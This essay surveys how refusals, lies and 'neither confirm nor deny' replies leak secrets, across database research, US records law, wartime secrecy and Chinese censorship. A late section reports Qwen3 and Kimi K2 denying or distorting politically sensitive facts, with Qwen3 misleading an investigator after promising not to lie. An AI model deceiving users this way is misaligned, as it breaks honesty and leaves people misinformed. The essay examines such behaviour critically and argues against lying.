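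The example with five people shows why that matters. Suppose one user knows that max(x₁, x₂, x₃) is 10, and the system has given max(x₃, x₄, x₅) only to somebody else. When the first user requests max(x₁, x₂), the auditor answers if the other maximum was below 10 and denies the request if it was 10 or more. The first user can therefore tell whether the other maximum was below 10, even though she never received it. Only someone with the whole history can simulate the denial, so a system with a shared history would have to publish every answer to all its users.

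Even then, one user can make the database much less useful to everyone else. Someone who requests the 999 neighbouring sums uses up nearly all the information that Audit Expert can release. A researcher who later asks for the total for all the women in the table will get it only if it can be calculated from sums already released.

### The move to noisy answers

For these reasons, work on private statistics has largely moved from exact answers with denials to noisy answers. Kenthapadi's *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* already covered both approaches. Differential privacy makes no assumption about what the asker knows, and its limits on disclosure add up across questions and users, so the keeper can set one budget for everybody. But the noise has to be large enough. In 2003 Dinur and Nissim proved that an attacker can reconstruct a database with good accuracy from a large number of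 aggregate statistics, even if they contain small random errors. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, attacked the method used by TableBuilder, the Australian statistics bureau's online census tool, which keeps noise within a fixed range. Using synthetic data, they asked different questions that had the same true answer and averaged the results to remove the noise. With noise of at most 2 in either direction, 400 questions per value were enough to recover the counts for a column with more than 107 possible values. They recommend noise that grows with the number of questions, as differential privacy requires, but *QuerySnout* notes that such systems are difficult to build correctly with reasonable accuracy. The method that Asghar and Kaafar attacked also replaces small counts with 0, which in effect refuses the question, and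 their attack could distinguish those zeros from real ones.

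## Is it safer to refuse, to lie, or to do both?

Adding noise works for totals because a slightly wrong total is still useful, but a yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong. If an employer asks a database whether a job applicant has cancer, the database can give the true answer, give a false one, or refuse to answer.

Researchers on logical databases, which store statements instead of columns of figures, have studied this choice since the 1980s. In *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets* (1983), George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet saw that a refusal could give a secret away, two decades before Kenthapadi and colleagues showed the same for statistical auditors. In 1995 Piero Bonatti, Sarit Kraus and V. S. Subrahmanian proposed lying instead, which in this literature means giving a false answer. Researchers now call the field controlled query evaluation.

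### A log, a list of secrets and a censor

In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert describe a system with four parts. The log holds everything the user is assumed to know, including some background facts and all the answers so far. The policy lists the potential secrets, which are statements the user must never be able to establish. For each new question, the censor works out what the user could infer from the log and each possible answer, then decides what to do. The last part turns that decision into a reply.

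The secrets are "potential" because they need protection only if they are true. An employer may learn that an applicant doesn't have cancer, but must not learn that she does. (A stricter kind of policy protects a statement and its opposite, so that the user can't learn either. The literature calls this a secrecy.)

The system is safe if, for each potential secret, there is another possible database in which the secret is false and which would have produced the same replies. If the secret is that an applicant is ill, for example, the user can never rule out that the applicant is healthy.

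*Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution* (Biskup, 2016) describes a patient called Lisa, who has a broken arm and a broken leg. The user already knows that a broken arm means a low workload and that a broken leg means high costs. The policy protects the combination of low workload and high costs, which an employer might hold against her. The user asks about the arm, and the censor allows the answer, because a low workload alone is not a secret. The user then asks about the leg. A "yes" would reveal the combination, so the censor refuses. If the user had asked about the leg first, the censor would have answered and then refused the question about the arm.

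### Refusing harmless answers

If Lisa's leg is not broken, answering "no" exposes nothing. But if the censor refuses only when the true answer is "yes", anyone who knows that rule can infer from a refusal that her leg is broken.

| Rule | Leg is broken | Leg is not broken |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only if the true answer is harmful | Refusal | "No" |
| Refuse if either answer would be harmful | Refusal | Refusal |

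Under the first rule, the system refuses only if the leg is broken. A user who knows the rule and the policy can therefore read a refusal as a "yes", which is the meta-inference the system has to prevent. Under the second rule, the system refuses whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". Biskup and Weibert call the refusal to give a harmless "no" an additional refusal.

Under the second rule, the censor adds "yes" to the log and checks whether a secret follows, then does the same with "no". It refuses if a secret follows in either case, and otherwise looks up whether the leg is broken and answers. Because refusals don't depend on the true value, someone with the same log and policy could predict every one, so the rule is simulatable.

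*No-Go Theorems for Data Privacy* (Studer, 2020) defines several desirable properties of a censor and proves that certain combinations of them are impossible. The table shows how such a conflict arises. Under the first rule, the censor never lies and refuses only when the correct answer would expose a secret, so only a database containing the secret could have produced the refusal. To leave its users in doubt, a truthful censor must also refuse some questions it could have answered harmlessly.

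Biskup and Weibert see a compensating advantage in a truthful censor, which is that every answer it gives is correct. This matters in a hospital where doctors and nurses choose medication based on the records.

### Lying instead

A censor that lies tells the user that Lisa's leg is not broken when it is. It gives the same reply when the leg is intact, so the reply doesn't reveal whether the leg is broken. The user also sees no sign that the censor is withholding anything.

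One lie usually leads to others. If the user next asks whether Lisa's costs are high, the true answer is "yes", but that would reveal the secret when combined with her low workload, so the censor has to say "no" again. It therefore logs its lies along with its true answers and treats them all as things the user believes. If the log contained a contradiction, the user would know that the system had lied.

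Two secrets create a harder problem. Suppose the policy protects "the applicant has cancer" and "the applicant has AIDS", and the employer already knows that she has one of the two. If he asks whether it is cancer, "yes" tells him she has cancer and "no" tells him she has AIDS, so a censor that may lie but not refuse has no safe reply. *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) calls this a "hopeless situation".

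To avoid this problem, a lying censor must prevent the user from learning that *any* of the secrets is true. This means protecting their disjunction, the statement that joins them all with "or". When the employer first asks whether the applicant has cancer or AIDS, the censor must say "no". After that, the censor can always answer the next question with a lie. If "yes" and "no" would each imply the disjunction when added to the log, the log would already imply it, and the censor has never allowed that.

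This protection quickly becomes absurd. If a hospital listed each patient's illness as a potential secret, a lying censor would have to maintain that nobody in the hospital is ill. No visitor would believe it, and the method can't start if the user already knows that somebody is ill.

But the refusing censor reveals too much when asked the same question. "Cancer or AIDS" exposes neither secret by itself, so the censor truthfully tells the employer that the applicant has one or the other. By the formal definition she is still protected, because the employer can't tell which illness she has, but the employer will probably reject her anyway. To prevent this, an administrator must add "cancer or AIDS" to the policy by hand.

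### Combining the two

The third strategy combines lying and refusing. The censor first checks the correct answer and gives it if it is harmless. If the correct answer would expose a secret, the censor checks the opposite answer and gives that lie if it is harmless. If both answers would expose a secret, the censor refuses.

| Answers that would expose a secret | Refusal only | Lying only | Combination |
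|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Correct answer | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Only "yes" | Refusal | "No" | "No" |
| Only "no" | Refusal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Both | Refusal | Never arises | Refusal |

In the "lying only" column, an answer also counts as harmful if it would reveal that at least one of the secrets is true.

*Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) compares refusing, lying and combining the two in a single framework, under different assumptions about what users know about the policy. The combination is safe even when users know exactly which statements are protected. It can also distort fewer answers than either strategy alone. It doesn't have to protect every disjunction, and it can give a correct "no" where a censor that only refuses would give no answer.

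The combination gives more correct answers, but a user who knows the policy and the rule can't rely on the extra ones. Each row of the table except the first contains the same reply whatever the truth is. In the second row, the user can't tell a correct "no" from a lie, so he learns nothing from it, just as he would learn nothing from a refusal.

In one example, a user knows that exactly one of six employees, A to F, has a certain illness and asks about each in alphabetical order. The policy protects each employee's diagnosis. The refusing censor refuses all six questions. The lying censor can't operate, because the user knows that one of the six secrets is true. The combined censor says "no" for A, B, C and D. By then the log implies that the ill employee is E or F, so either answer about E would expose somebody, and the censor refuses the last two questions.

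It gives these replies no matter who is ill. If A is ill, the user has received one lie and three correct answers. A user who knows the rule learns nothing from the replies, but one who doesn't will wrongly suspect E and F because their names came last. A colleague who asks in reverse order will suspect A and B instead, and will be right about A only by luck.

The ranking changes if users don't know what is secret. *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) compared pure refusal with pure lying in this case and found that refusal can give more useful answers while protecting the same secrets. A user who can't see the policy can't tell which row of the table a refusal came from, so a refusing censor needs fewer additional refusals, while a lying censor still has to protect the disjunctions.

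It would be unwise to count on attackers not knowing what is secret, since most people can guess that a medical database protects diagnoses. In *A False Sense of Security*, Bonatti criticises several later methods that check only whether a secret follows logically from the visible facts. These methods protect nothing if the attacker knows how they work or knows the general rules of the subject, and the papers don't state the assumption that the attacker knows neither. Many of the methods produce a different censored version for each database, so an attacker who knows the method can work backwards from the censored version to recover what was removed. Bonatti recommends the test that Biskup and Weibert use, in which the system must behave exactly as it would if there were no secret to hide.

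Questions containing "or" still cause problems in recent work. Suppose a company may reveal a customer's name or date of birth, but not both. It can censor the record in two equally good ways, by removing the name or by removing the date, so a cautious system might confirm only statements that are true in both versions. It will confirm neither the name nor the date alone, because each is missing from one version. But it will confirm "this is her name or that is her date of birth", because each version contains one of them. If the database held only one of them, the system would have confirmed that one, so the three replies together reveal that both guesses are right. Cima, Lembo and colleagues, in *Controlled Query Evaluation in DL-Lite through Epistemic Protection Policies*, found that this approach is safe for simple questions but not for questions joined by "or". A stricter approach, which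 uses only the facts that appear in every censored version, is safe for both.

### How "I don't know" can disclose a secret

Real databases have gaps, so a question can have three outcomes: the record implies "yes", it implies "no", or it doesn't settle the question and the honest reply is "I don't know".

An honest "I don't know" can sometimes reveal a secret. Suppose a personnel office leaves the "previous employer" field blank only for former intelligence officers. Answering "I don't know" when asked about someone's previous employer then reveals that the person is one of them. The 2005 version of Biskup and Weibert's system therefore lets the censor treat "I don't know" as a harmful answer.

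It can also make a later refusal more revealing. Biskup and Weibert show this with an abstract example that also works in a hospital. The user knows that patients on ward 1 have illness X and all other patients have illness Y. Both diagnoses are secret. The censor refuses a question if the record contains a harmful answer, but tells the user if the record contains no answer.

The user asks whether a patient has a single room, and the system replies "I don't know". He asks whether she has a single room *if* she is on ward 1, and it replies "yes". If the record placed her on ward 1, this rule would imply that she had a single room, and the first reply would not have been "I don't know". The record therefore doesn't place her on ward 1. He now asks whether she is on ward 1, and the censor refuses. If the record had no ward for her, the reply would have been "I don't know". The record must therefore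 contain a ward other than ward 1, so she has illness Y.

To prevent this, the censor has to refuse the last question even if the record contains no ward. Biskup and Weibert's full rule is as follows:

| Answers that would expose a secret | Record implies "yes" | Record implies "no" | Record doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Refusal | Refusal | Additional refusal |
| Only "yes" | Refusal | "No" | Additional refusal |
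| Only "no" | "Yes" | Refusal | Additional refusal |
| Neither | "Yes" | "No" | "I don't know" |

A safe censor of this kind provably needs at least three additional refusals, all to conceal that the system has no secrets to protect.

In the second row, the gaps make the system more helpful than its counterpart for complete databases. The censor can tell users that a healthy patient is healthy, because a refusal might mean either illness or a missing record. This satisfies the definition, which requires only that the patient might not be ill, however unlikely that is. Suppose the record shows illness for 10% of patients, health for 85% and nothing for the remaining 5%. The censor refuses for 15% of patients, and two thirds of those have a record of illness, so a refusal raises the probability of recorded illness from 10% to 67%.

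So the logical tradition has a weakness similar to that of auditors who guarded only against exact disclosure. A secret counts as safe as long as one innocent explanation remains, however improbable. The rule for complete databases avoids this problem when it refuses, because it would have refused for every patient about whom the user knows the same things.

### Counting every clue as a leak

In *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* (2022), Primal Pappachan and his co-authors proposed a much stricter standard called full deniability. A hidden value is protected only if the user learns nothing new about it from the visible data. Ruling out even one of its possible values counts as a leak.

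*Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data*, the extended version of this work by Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues, uses the example of a table of university employees in which staff in California can't earn more per hour than faculty there. A user who finds out that faculty there earn $200 an hour knows that a staff member's hidden pay is no higher than that. Older methods allow this because the exact figure is still unknown. Under full deniability it is a leak, so the system must hide more of the table.

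Such rules can reveal much of the data that was meant to stay secret. In a test on artificial tax records, the researchers deleted the column that gave each person's state, and an ordinary data-cleaning program correctly restored every entry from the remaining data.

Their remedy works in rounds. The system finds the visible entries that could narrow down a hidden one, blanks out as few of them as it can, and then checks whether anything still narrows down the new blanks. In their experiments, it had to hide little additional data.

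A blank is a kind of refusal, however, and its position can reveal information. Suppose one employee's state is secret, and another employee has the same postcode and a visible state. Anyone who compared the postcodes could work out the secret state, so the system blanks the second employee's postcode. A user who knows why it did this can infer that the two postcodes match, and so learn the secret state. The basic method avoids this problem by assuming that users can't tell which entries are sensitive, so its guarantee, though strict, depends on the kind of ignorance that Bonatti warns against relying on. The extended version studies what happens when this and other assumptions fail, and adapts its algorithms accordingly.

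### Should a language model lie?

Some language models from Chinese companies, including Qwen3 and Kimi K2, already deny or play down facts that the Chinese government considers sensitive, although they state the same facts correctly when asked in a different way.

In one test, an investigator who knew nothing about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, tried to learn about it by questioning Qwen3 without web access. Although the model promised at one point not to lie to him, he concluded that Falun Gong was a small organisation that had caused needless violence, and that claims of persecution were exaggerated. In fact, Falun Gong had tens of millions of followers at its peak, and international investigations have documented mass detention, torture and deaths in custody.

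It was just as hard to tell what information Kimi K2 had about a car attack that killed 35 people in the city of Zhuhai in November 2024. When asked what had happened to the driver, it replied that nobody had officially confirmed a trial or an execution. The questioners gave up and assumed that it lacked the information. An automated investigator later got the model to state that a court had sentenced the man to death and that he had been executed in January 2025.

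These cases suggest that lies protect information better than refusals do. A user who is refused can keep asking and needs only one answer to get what he wanted, but if the model lies, he has to work out which of its many answers are true. A handful of conversations is weak evidence, though, and the lies worked best on a person who had no background knowledge and no other source. That fits the theory, in which a lie misleads only a user who doesn't know the rule.

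The models also failed to lie consistently, which is the most important thing a lying censor must do. In one conversation, Kimi K2 denied that there had been an attack and then described it with the wrong month. In another, it gave the right date and the number of dead. A database can keep a log of its lies, but a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of what it told the same person yesterday. Anyone who asks twice and gets different answers learns that the model lies about the subject.

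The case for lying is strongest for the list of six candidates, where refusing to explain only the sixth reveals its hazard label. If the model gives a false but dull account of the sixth instead, the asker may move on. But everyone else who asks gets the same account, including a safety officer who needs to know that the substance in her store is dangerous. A false explanation is also much easier to catch than a false "no", because it contains many details that a reader can check in a library. A reader who finds that only the sixth account is wrong can infer that the sixth candidate is the hazardous one.

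Lying also makes answers unrelated to the secret less credible. If users know that a model denies every embarrassing incident, they can't rely on its denial of one that never happened, so the developer can no longer use the model to correct false rumours. How much trust users would lose is an empirical question, but they would almost certainly lose some. A refusal at least leaves the model's other answers credible, which is Biskup and Weibert's point about the hospital.

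Developers have mostly ruled out lying. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out how the companies' models should behave, both allow a model to withhold information but not to lie. Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies*, reports that most people similarly think keeping secrets is generally permissible and lying is generally wrong. The philosopher Sissela Bok, whom Lee quotes in *Bok*, holds that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does.

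A model also lies if it says "I don't know" about something it could explain, or falsely blames a technical fault. An honest model can hide the meaning of a refusal only by openly refusing harmless questions as well as the harmful one. Government agencies do the same when they neither confirm nor deny that a record exists. This works only if they also give that reply when there is no record.

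## How have governments confirmed secrets by trying to keep them?

Governments have long kept secrets by stopping people from writing about them, but a reader who followed the subject could notice that the writing had stopped. In the 1970s, US agencies began answering some records requests by refusing to confirm or deny that the records existed.

### A gap in the physics journals

In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign journals in a university library. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without anything striking them, and he wanted to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing new about nuclear fission, which had been one of the most active subjects in physics in 1939 and 1940. Flerov concluded that physicists in the West were working on a bomb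 in secret, and that April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

He was right about the secrecy. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission so that Germany couldn't use them. A single missing paper revealed nothing, because outsiders didn't know it existed. But together the missing papers left a gap in the literature on fission, just when the subject was most interesting.

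The gap had other possible explanations. Many physicists had moved to radar and other war work, and foreign journals were slow to reach a country under invasion. The lack of response to Flerov's own paper was weak evidence, since most papers get little response, but the disappearance of a whole field from the journals was much stronger. Even so, he could infer only that secret work was probably going on, not how far it had got.

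Flerov's letter is good evidence of what he inferred, but there is weaker evidence that it changed Soviet policy. Stalin's government authorised an atomic project later in 1942, but Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since 1941, so the decision didn't depend on Flerov's reading of the journals.

To hide the gap, editors would have had to keep printing some harmless papers on fission or hold back papers in other fields too. The second option would have slowed a lot of research unrelated to a bomb.

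### A story that officials left on sale

In 1943 the writer Cleve Cartmill suggested a story about a futuristic super-bomb to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Campbell liked the idea and sent him background material from unclassified scientific journals. The story, "Deadline", went on sale in February 1944, while the Manhattan Project was still secret. It described an atomic bomb in enough detail that security agents suspected a leak and visited the magazine. The details came from Campbell, who had a technical education and had read what physicists published on the subject before they stopped publishing.

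By later accounts, the agents wanted the issue off the newsstands. Campbell is said to have replied that withdrawing it would advertise the existence of a bomb project. His readers expected stories about atomic power and would notice if these stopped. The officials dropped the demand.

The story and the inquiry are well documented. Campbell's argument is less certain, because it survives mostly in retellings that flatter him, and he also had a commercial reason to keep his magazine on sale. The reasoning is sound whoever made it first. In this case the officials withheld nothing from the public, so a reader comparing the March issue with earlier ones would have found no change in policy to interpret.

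Campbell and Cartmill, who had made up a bomb from library material, learned from the agents' questions that the government took it seriously. The agents could hardly have looked for a leak without asking questions, but they could at least limit how many people they asked.

### What the government objected to

In 1979 the US Department of Energy sued *The Progressive*, a political magazine, to stop it from publishing an article by the activist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had compiled the article from publicly available sources. The department relied on a doctrine called "born secret", under which certain information about nuclear weapons is classified as soon as anyone creates it, including a private citizen. In March Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary injunction against publication.

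To get the injunction, the government had to argue that the article contained real secrets and indicate which material it objected to. Until then, Morland's account had been an outsider's guess, and readers without access to classified files couldn't reliably tell its correct parts from its mistakes. Governments don't usually go to court to suppress an amateur's errors, so the lawsuit made the article far more credible.

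A group of physicists at Argonne, a government-funded laboratory, complained to Senator John Glenn that the government had tacitly acknowledged that Morland's account was substantially correct, something nobody could have established from unclassified sources.

Objecting to particular passages discloses more than objecting to the whole. If an article makes ten technical claims and an official objects to three, that choice is one of 120 possible sets of three and carries up to 6.9 bits of information. The objections identify hazards, much as the entries on a published control list do. An official who objects to the entire article avoids singling out particular claims, but still suggests that something in it is right.

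The government dropped the case in September 1979, after a newspaper printed a letter that covered similar ground, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. Of the three cases, this one has the best evidence that the government sent a signal, because much of the dispute took place in open court. There is no comparable evidence that a foreign weapons programme used the signal, though one that did would probably not announce it.

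The Justice Department later faced a similar problem on a larger scale. In July 2017 a Senate committee published a list of 152 news articles that allegedly contained leaks of classified information. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the journalist Jason Leopold and his employer, BuzzFeed News, asked the department the next day for its records about the articles. The department's National Security Division would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. If it had confirmed having records for some articles and denied having them for others, readers could have used the list to guess which reporters had obtained real secrets.

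### Two copies of one document

Agencies also disclose information by censoring the same document twice. One official blacks out some passages of a memo. Years later another official, who may not have seen the first censored copy, blacks out different passages in response to another request.

Suppose the first copy hides a name and a date, and the second hides the date and a place. A reader who compares them can recover the name and the place, but not the date. The customer's name and date of birth in the last section leaked in much the same way.

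The reader also learns what a censor once considered sensitive wherever one copy shows a word that the other conceals. Several such differences make it easier to guess what is under the remaining black boxes.

Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2012), a post on the blog of the National Security Archive, which collects declassified records, presented a fuller release of a document about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. A reader commented that an older copy on the archive's website still concealed words such as "Navy" and "Matador". This small example proves that comparing the two copies can reveal what was redacted, since the newly visible words are the government's own text. But it is little evidence of how often the method exposes anything important, because the government had chosen to release the words, and the comparison added only the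 fact that it had once withheld them.

An agency can prevent the problem by recording every release and checking each new copy against that record, as a query auditor does with past answers.

### A reply that doesn't depend on the files

The same ship gave its name to a more systematic method. In March 1975 several news organisations reported that the *Glomar Explorer*, publicly listed as a private company's research vessel, belonged to the US government. Further stories described the CIA's efforts to persuade journalists not to publish. Harriet Ann Phillippi, a journalist, then requested the CIA's records of those efforts under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records.

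The CIA replied that whether it had any such records was itself classified. Judge Wright (1976), in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency*, compared this to withholding a document stating whether the agency has the records. The appeals court sent the case back because the CIA had defended its position mainly in sealed statements. The CIA first had to explain its position in public, in as much detail as possible, and let Phillippi challenge the explanation. In 1981 the same court held that the CIA could withhold its documents about suppressing the story, as the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1981) reported. Lawyers now call a refusal to confirm or deny the existence of records a Glomar response.

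Official silence left the public with a wide range of guesses. Bennett (2024) recounts that the *Washington Post* reported the recovery of the entire 324-foot submarine, with its missiles and codes. In fact the ship had raised only part of it. In 1981 an appeals court wondered whether the vessel had a purpose other than salvage or mining. These mistakes suggest that the silence protected the operation's details, although the press had already exposed the operation itself.

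An agency has to give this reply even when it has no records. The National Security Agency (NSA) explained why in an affidavit that Judge Millett (2025) quotes in *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability v. United States Department of Justice*. Suppose the agency tells the public that it has no intelligence on Persons A and B, but says that it can't respond about Person C. Everyone can then infer that C is a target, has been in touch with one, or appears in a collected communication. The denials do as much damage as the refusal, because adversaries learn from them that A's and B's communications are secure.

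The agency therefore has to decide how to reply from the question alone, so its reply doesn't depend on what its files contain. In the 2025 case, a privacy group had asked six agencies for records about the surveillance of 48 named current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees. All six gave Glomar responses without searching their files. The group objected that an agency that hasn't searched can't know whether it holds harmless documents it could release. The court ruled that no search was necessary, because the agency could not report the result without defeating the purpose of the reply.

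The rule also has to cover agencies that may have no such programme. One of the group's requests concerned "upstream" collection, in which an agency gathers messages as they cross the internet's main cables. The NSA was the only agency that the government had officially acknowledged doing this. If the State Department had said it had no upstream records while the FBI declined to answer, this would have suggested that the FBI was involved. All six agencies avoided this by giving identical replies.

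The same principle applies within a single request. The January order in *Pickering v. CIA* (2026) quotes a letter in which the CIA neither confirms nor denies having records that would reveal a classified association with the requester's client, but only "to the extent" that the request seeks such records. An agency can give this conditional reply about someone with no connection to it as easily as about one of its agents. The FBI took less than a week to give a Glomar response to a 2023 request for its entire file on Bola Tinubu, then president-elect of Nigeria, according to *Greenspan vs USA* (2025). This response reveals nothing about Tinubu if the bureau would reply in the same way about any foreign politician.

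### When officials have already said too much

An agency can't use a Glomar response to conceal something it has already admitted. In January 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records about the use of drones to kill targeted individuals. The CIA refused to say whether it had any, arguing that an answer would show whether it was involved in drone strikes or at least had an intelligence interest in them.

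Judge Garland (2013), in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency*, rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records on drone strikes. The court declined to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible", because officials had already discussed the strikes in public. President Obama had talked about drone strikes on al-Qaeda in an online forum, and his counterterrorism adviser had given a speech about them. In 2009 Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, had told an audience that the strikes in Pakistan were very precise and called them "the only game in town". He could hardly have known how precise they were if the agency had no documents about them.

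The judges relied only on public statements and did not need CIA files, so their ruling disclosed nothing new. A careful newspaper reader could have reached the same conclusion.

The CIA could still try a "no number, no list" response, as it already had in a New York case. In this response, an agency admits that it has records but won't say how many, what kind or when they were written. Such details can reveal a lot, since a thick file that begins in a particular month suggests when an operation started. Garland left the lower court to decide whether the CIA could use this response, and warned that an agency would need an unusually persuasive justification.

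Only official statements defeat a Glomar response in this court. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) contrasts the drone case with the privacy group's own suit against the NSA, in which the agency could keep silent about a partnership with Google even though news organisations had reported it widely. A statement by the President counts as official, but one by an unrelated agency does not.

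An official admission can do harm even if it changes nobody's beliefs, so the reply can serve a purpose even when it protects a "secret" that any newspaper reader knows. A foreign government can ignore a press report more easily than an admission. In the *Glomar Explorer* litigation, the President's national security adviser argued that acknowledging the role of particular agencies could severely damage foreign relations.

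Spitzer and Michelman (2024), in *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency*, asked the Supreme Court to settle whether judges may consider evidence other than official acknowledgement that records exist. They argued that the federal appeals court in New York lets judges weigh any evidence that bears on the question, while the one in Washington does not. Their client wanted records about whether the CIA had controlled Camp 7, part of the Guantánamo Bay naval base, during a five-month period. The CIA released two redacted documents, identified a third, and gave a Glomar response about any others, according to the government's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* by Sauer, Roth and colleagues. The Washington court upheld that response, and the ACLU of the District of Columbia's page on the litigation, *Connell v. CIA*, lists the case as closed.

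### Who checks a reply that reveals nothing?

The ACLU's lawyers object that a Glomar response defeats a request completely, without requiring the agency to explain why the contents of any document are exempt. This tempts agencies to abuse it. Ordinarily, the agency must describe the documents it is withholding, and the requester can dispute its reasons one by one. After a Glomar response, the requester has no list to dispute. The judge can decide from the agency's sworn statements alone, gives them considerable deference on national security, and asks only whether the justification is "logical or plausible".

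The ACLU of the District of Columbia also reports that the CIA has been using the Glomar response more and more. That is hard to check in official statistics because, as Unredacted's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2014) notes, the government counts Glomar responses as full denials. They are therefore an unknown share of the 30,727 full denials that agencies issued in the 2013 financial year.

The agencies answer that both "yes" and "no" would help the people they are watching. Someone who learns that the government has intercepted a contact's messages can change how they communicate, while someone who learns that it hasn't can carry on and knows where surveillance has gaps. In Millett's case, the agencies added that even small disclosures accumulate into a "road map" of which channels remain secure. Database researchers would recognise this as an attack that combines many individually harmless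 answers.

The agencies are right about Persons A, B and C. Their argument also covers nearly any question about whom they watch, including questions about illegal surveillance, so a legislator who was wrongly monitored gets the same reply as one who was never monitored.

Adding a check without undoing the protection is difficult. Suppose judges searched the files in secret and overruled the agency only when they found evidence of wrongdoing. The requester would learn that they had found none whenever they upheld a Glomar response, and that records existed whenever they overruled one. Judges can avoid this by relying on public facts, as in the drone case, but public facts rarely expose a well-hidden abuse. Inspectors or legislators with access to the files could look for abuses without reporting the result to the requester. The public would then have to trust them, though the Freedom of Information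 Act was meant to let people see for themselves.

### Drawing attention is a different effect

People often call all these cases examples of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes more people look for it. The name comes from the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

Flerov was already looking, and the silence changed what he believed. The Streisand effect is different because suppression draws more people's attention without necessarily telling them anything new. Nobody had doubted that the photograph showed Streisand's house. When France's intelligence agency allegedly asked for part of a French Wikipedia article to be removed, the publicity made the article the most-viewed page on the site. The lawsuit against *The Progressive* had both effects. It made Morland's article famous and more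 believable.

Giving everyone the same Glomar response protects secrets against inference, but the agency's refusal to answer can still make headlines.

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that visible censorship signals that a government has something to hide and can draw people towards it. She also described a third effect, which she and William Hobbs had found when China blocked Instagram.

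### What happened when China blocked Instagram

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, a few days into large protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October that were tagged with locations in mainland China. After the block, anyone posting from the mainland had to use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer abroad.

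The average number of people posting each day in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376. Instagram therefore lost nearly half its users in the sample to censorship and attracted no rush of new ones, the opposite of a Streisand effect. But the other 53% kept posting, and many people seem to have installed a VPN to do so. An app called VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China in one day.

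Once they had a VPN, they could also reach sites that China had blocked for years. New Twitter sign-ups from mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. Blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including some about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square, received about 160,000 more views than in the week before. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people looking for their photographs found political material they had not been seeking. Almost 80% of the accounts that the new Twitter users first followed were about arts, entertainment or sport.

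The protests might have caused the rush, so the researchers checked when and where it happened. Twitter use from the mainland rose little in the first two days of the protests, then jumped when the block began. There was no similar jump in Hong Kong, where people were closest to the protests but Instagram still worked.

These comparisons make it likely that the block caused the change, but the overall size of the change is much less certain. Only a small share of users tag their location, and estimates that 8 to 16 million people got round the block depend on guesses about that share. The Wikipedia figures also include readers outside China. The effect was still detectable three years later, when the dissident Liu Xiaobo died. Among Twitter users discussing his death, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as the earlier sign-up rate would predict.

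Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* that the pandemic caused a rush similar to those that follow sudden blocks. People got round the censors to find news about the crisis and then came across unrelated material that could damage the government.

### Suppression that nobody notices

Famous failures to suppress information, such as Streisand's attempt to suppress a photograph, are a biased sample because nobody tells stories about documents that disappeared unnoticed. The same bias affects the history of secrecy. Flerov noticed the gap in the journals because he was a specialist looking for replies to his own paper, and there is no count of the gaps that nobody noticed.

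China's ordinary censorship gives a better idea of how often suppression works. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that before the Instagram block, about 160,000 people a day posted on Twitter from the mainland, or 0.026% of its internet users. In Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked, 1.7% did, roughly 65 times the mainland rate. VPNs were not especially hard to get, and the government was not punishing people for using them. Their small cost and inconvenience, together with Chinese alternatives to the blocked sites, kept nearly everyone away. An article from the Open Technology Fund, which supports anti-censorship tools, also describes China's blocking as effective most of the time.

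Roberts attributes this to readers' impatience. Censors can slow a page down or bury it under other material, and most readers will go elsewhere without asking why. A user who blames a slow page on a bad connection doesn't see it as a refusal, so has no reason to suspect censorship. China slowed Google for years before blocking it completely in 2014. Hobbs and Roberts suggest the slowdown may have been a way to wean people off Google without prompting them to look for a VPN.

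## Do language models give away a confidential text while refusing to disclose it?

Developers often put confidential material in the system prompt, the text that a chatbot receives before the user's first message, and tell the model not to reveal it. AI personal assistants also load calendars, health records and passwords into the context, which is all the text a model works from when it writes a reply. The model calculates each word from the whole context, so the secret is an input to every answer and every refusal. Officials, by contrast, can decide to give a Glomar response before they open the file.

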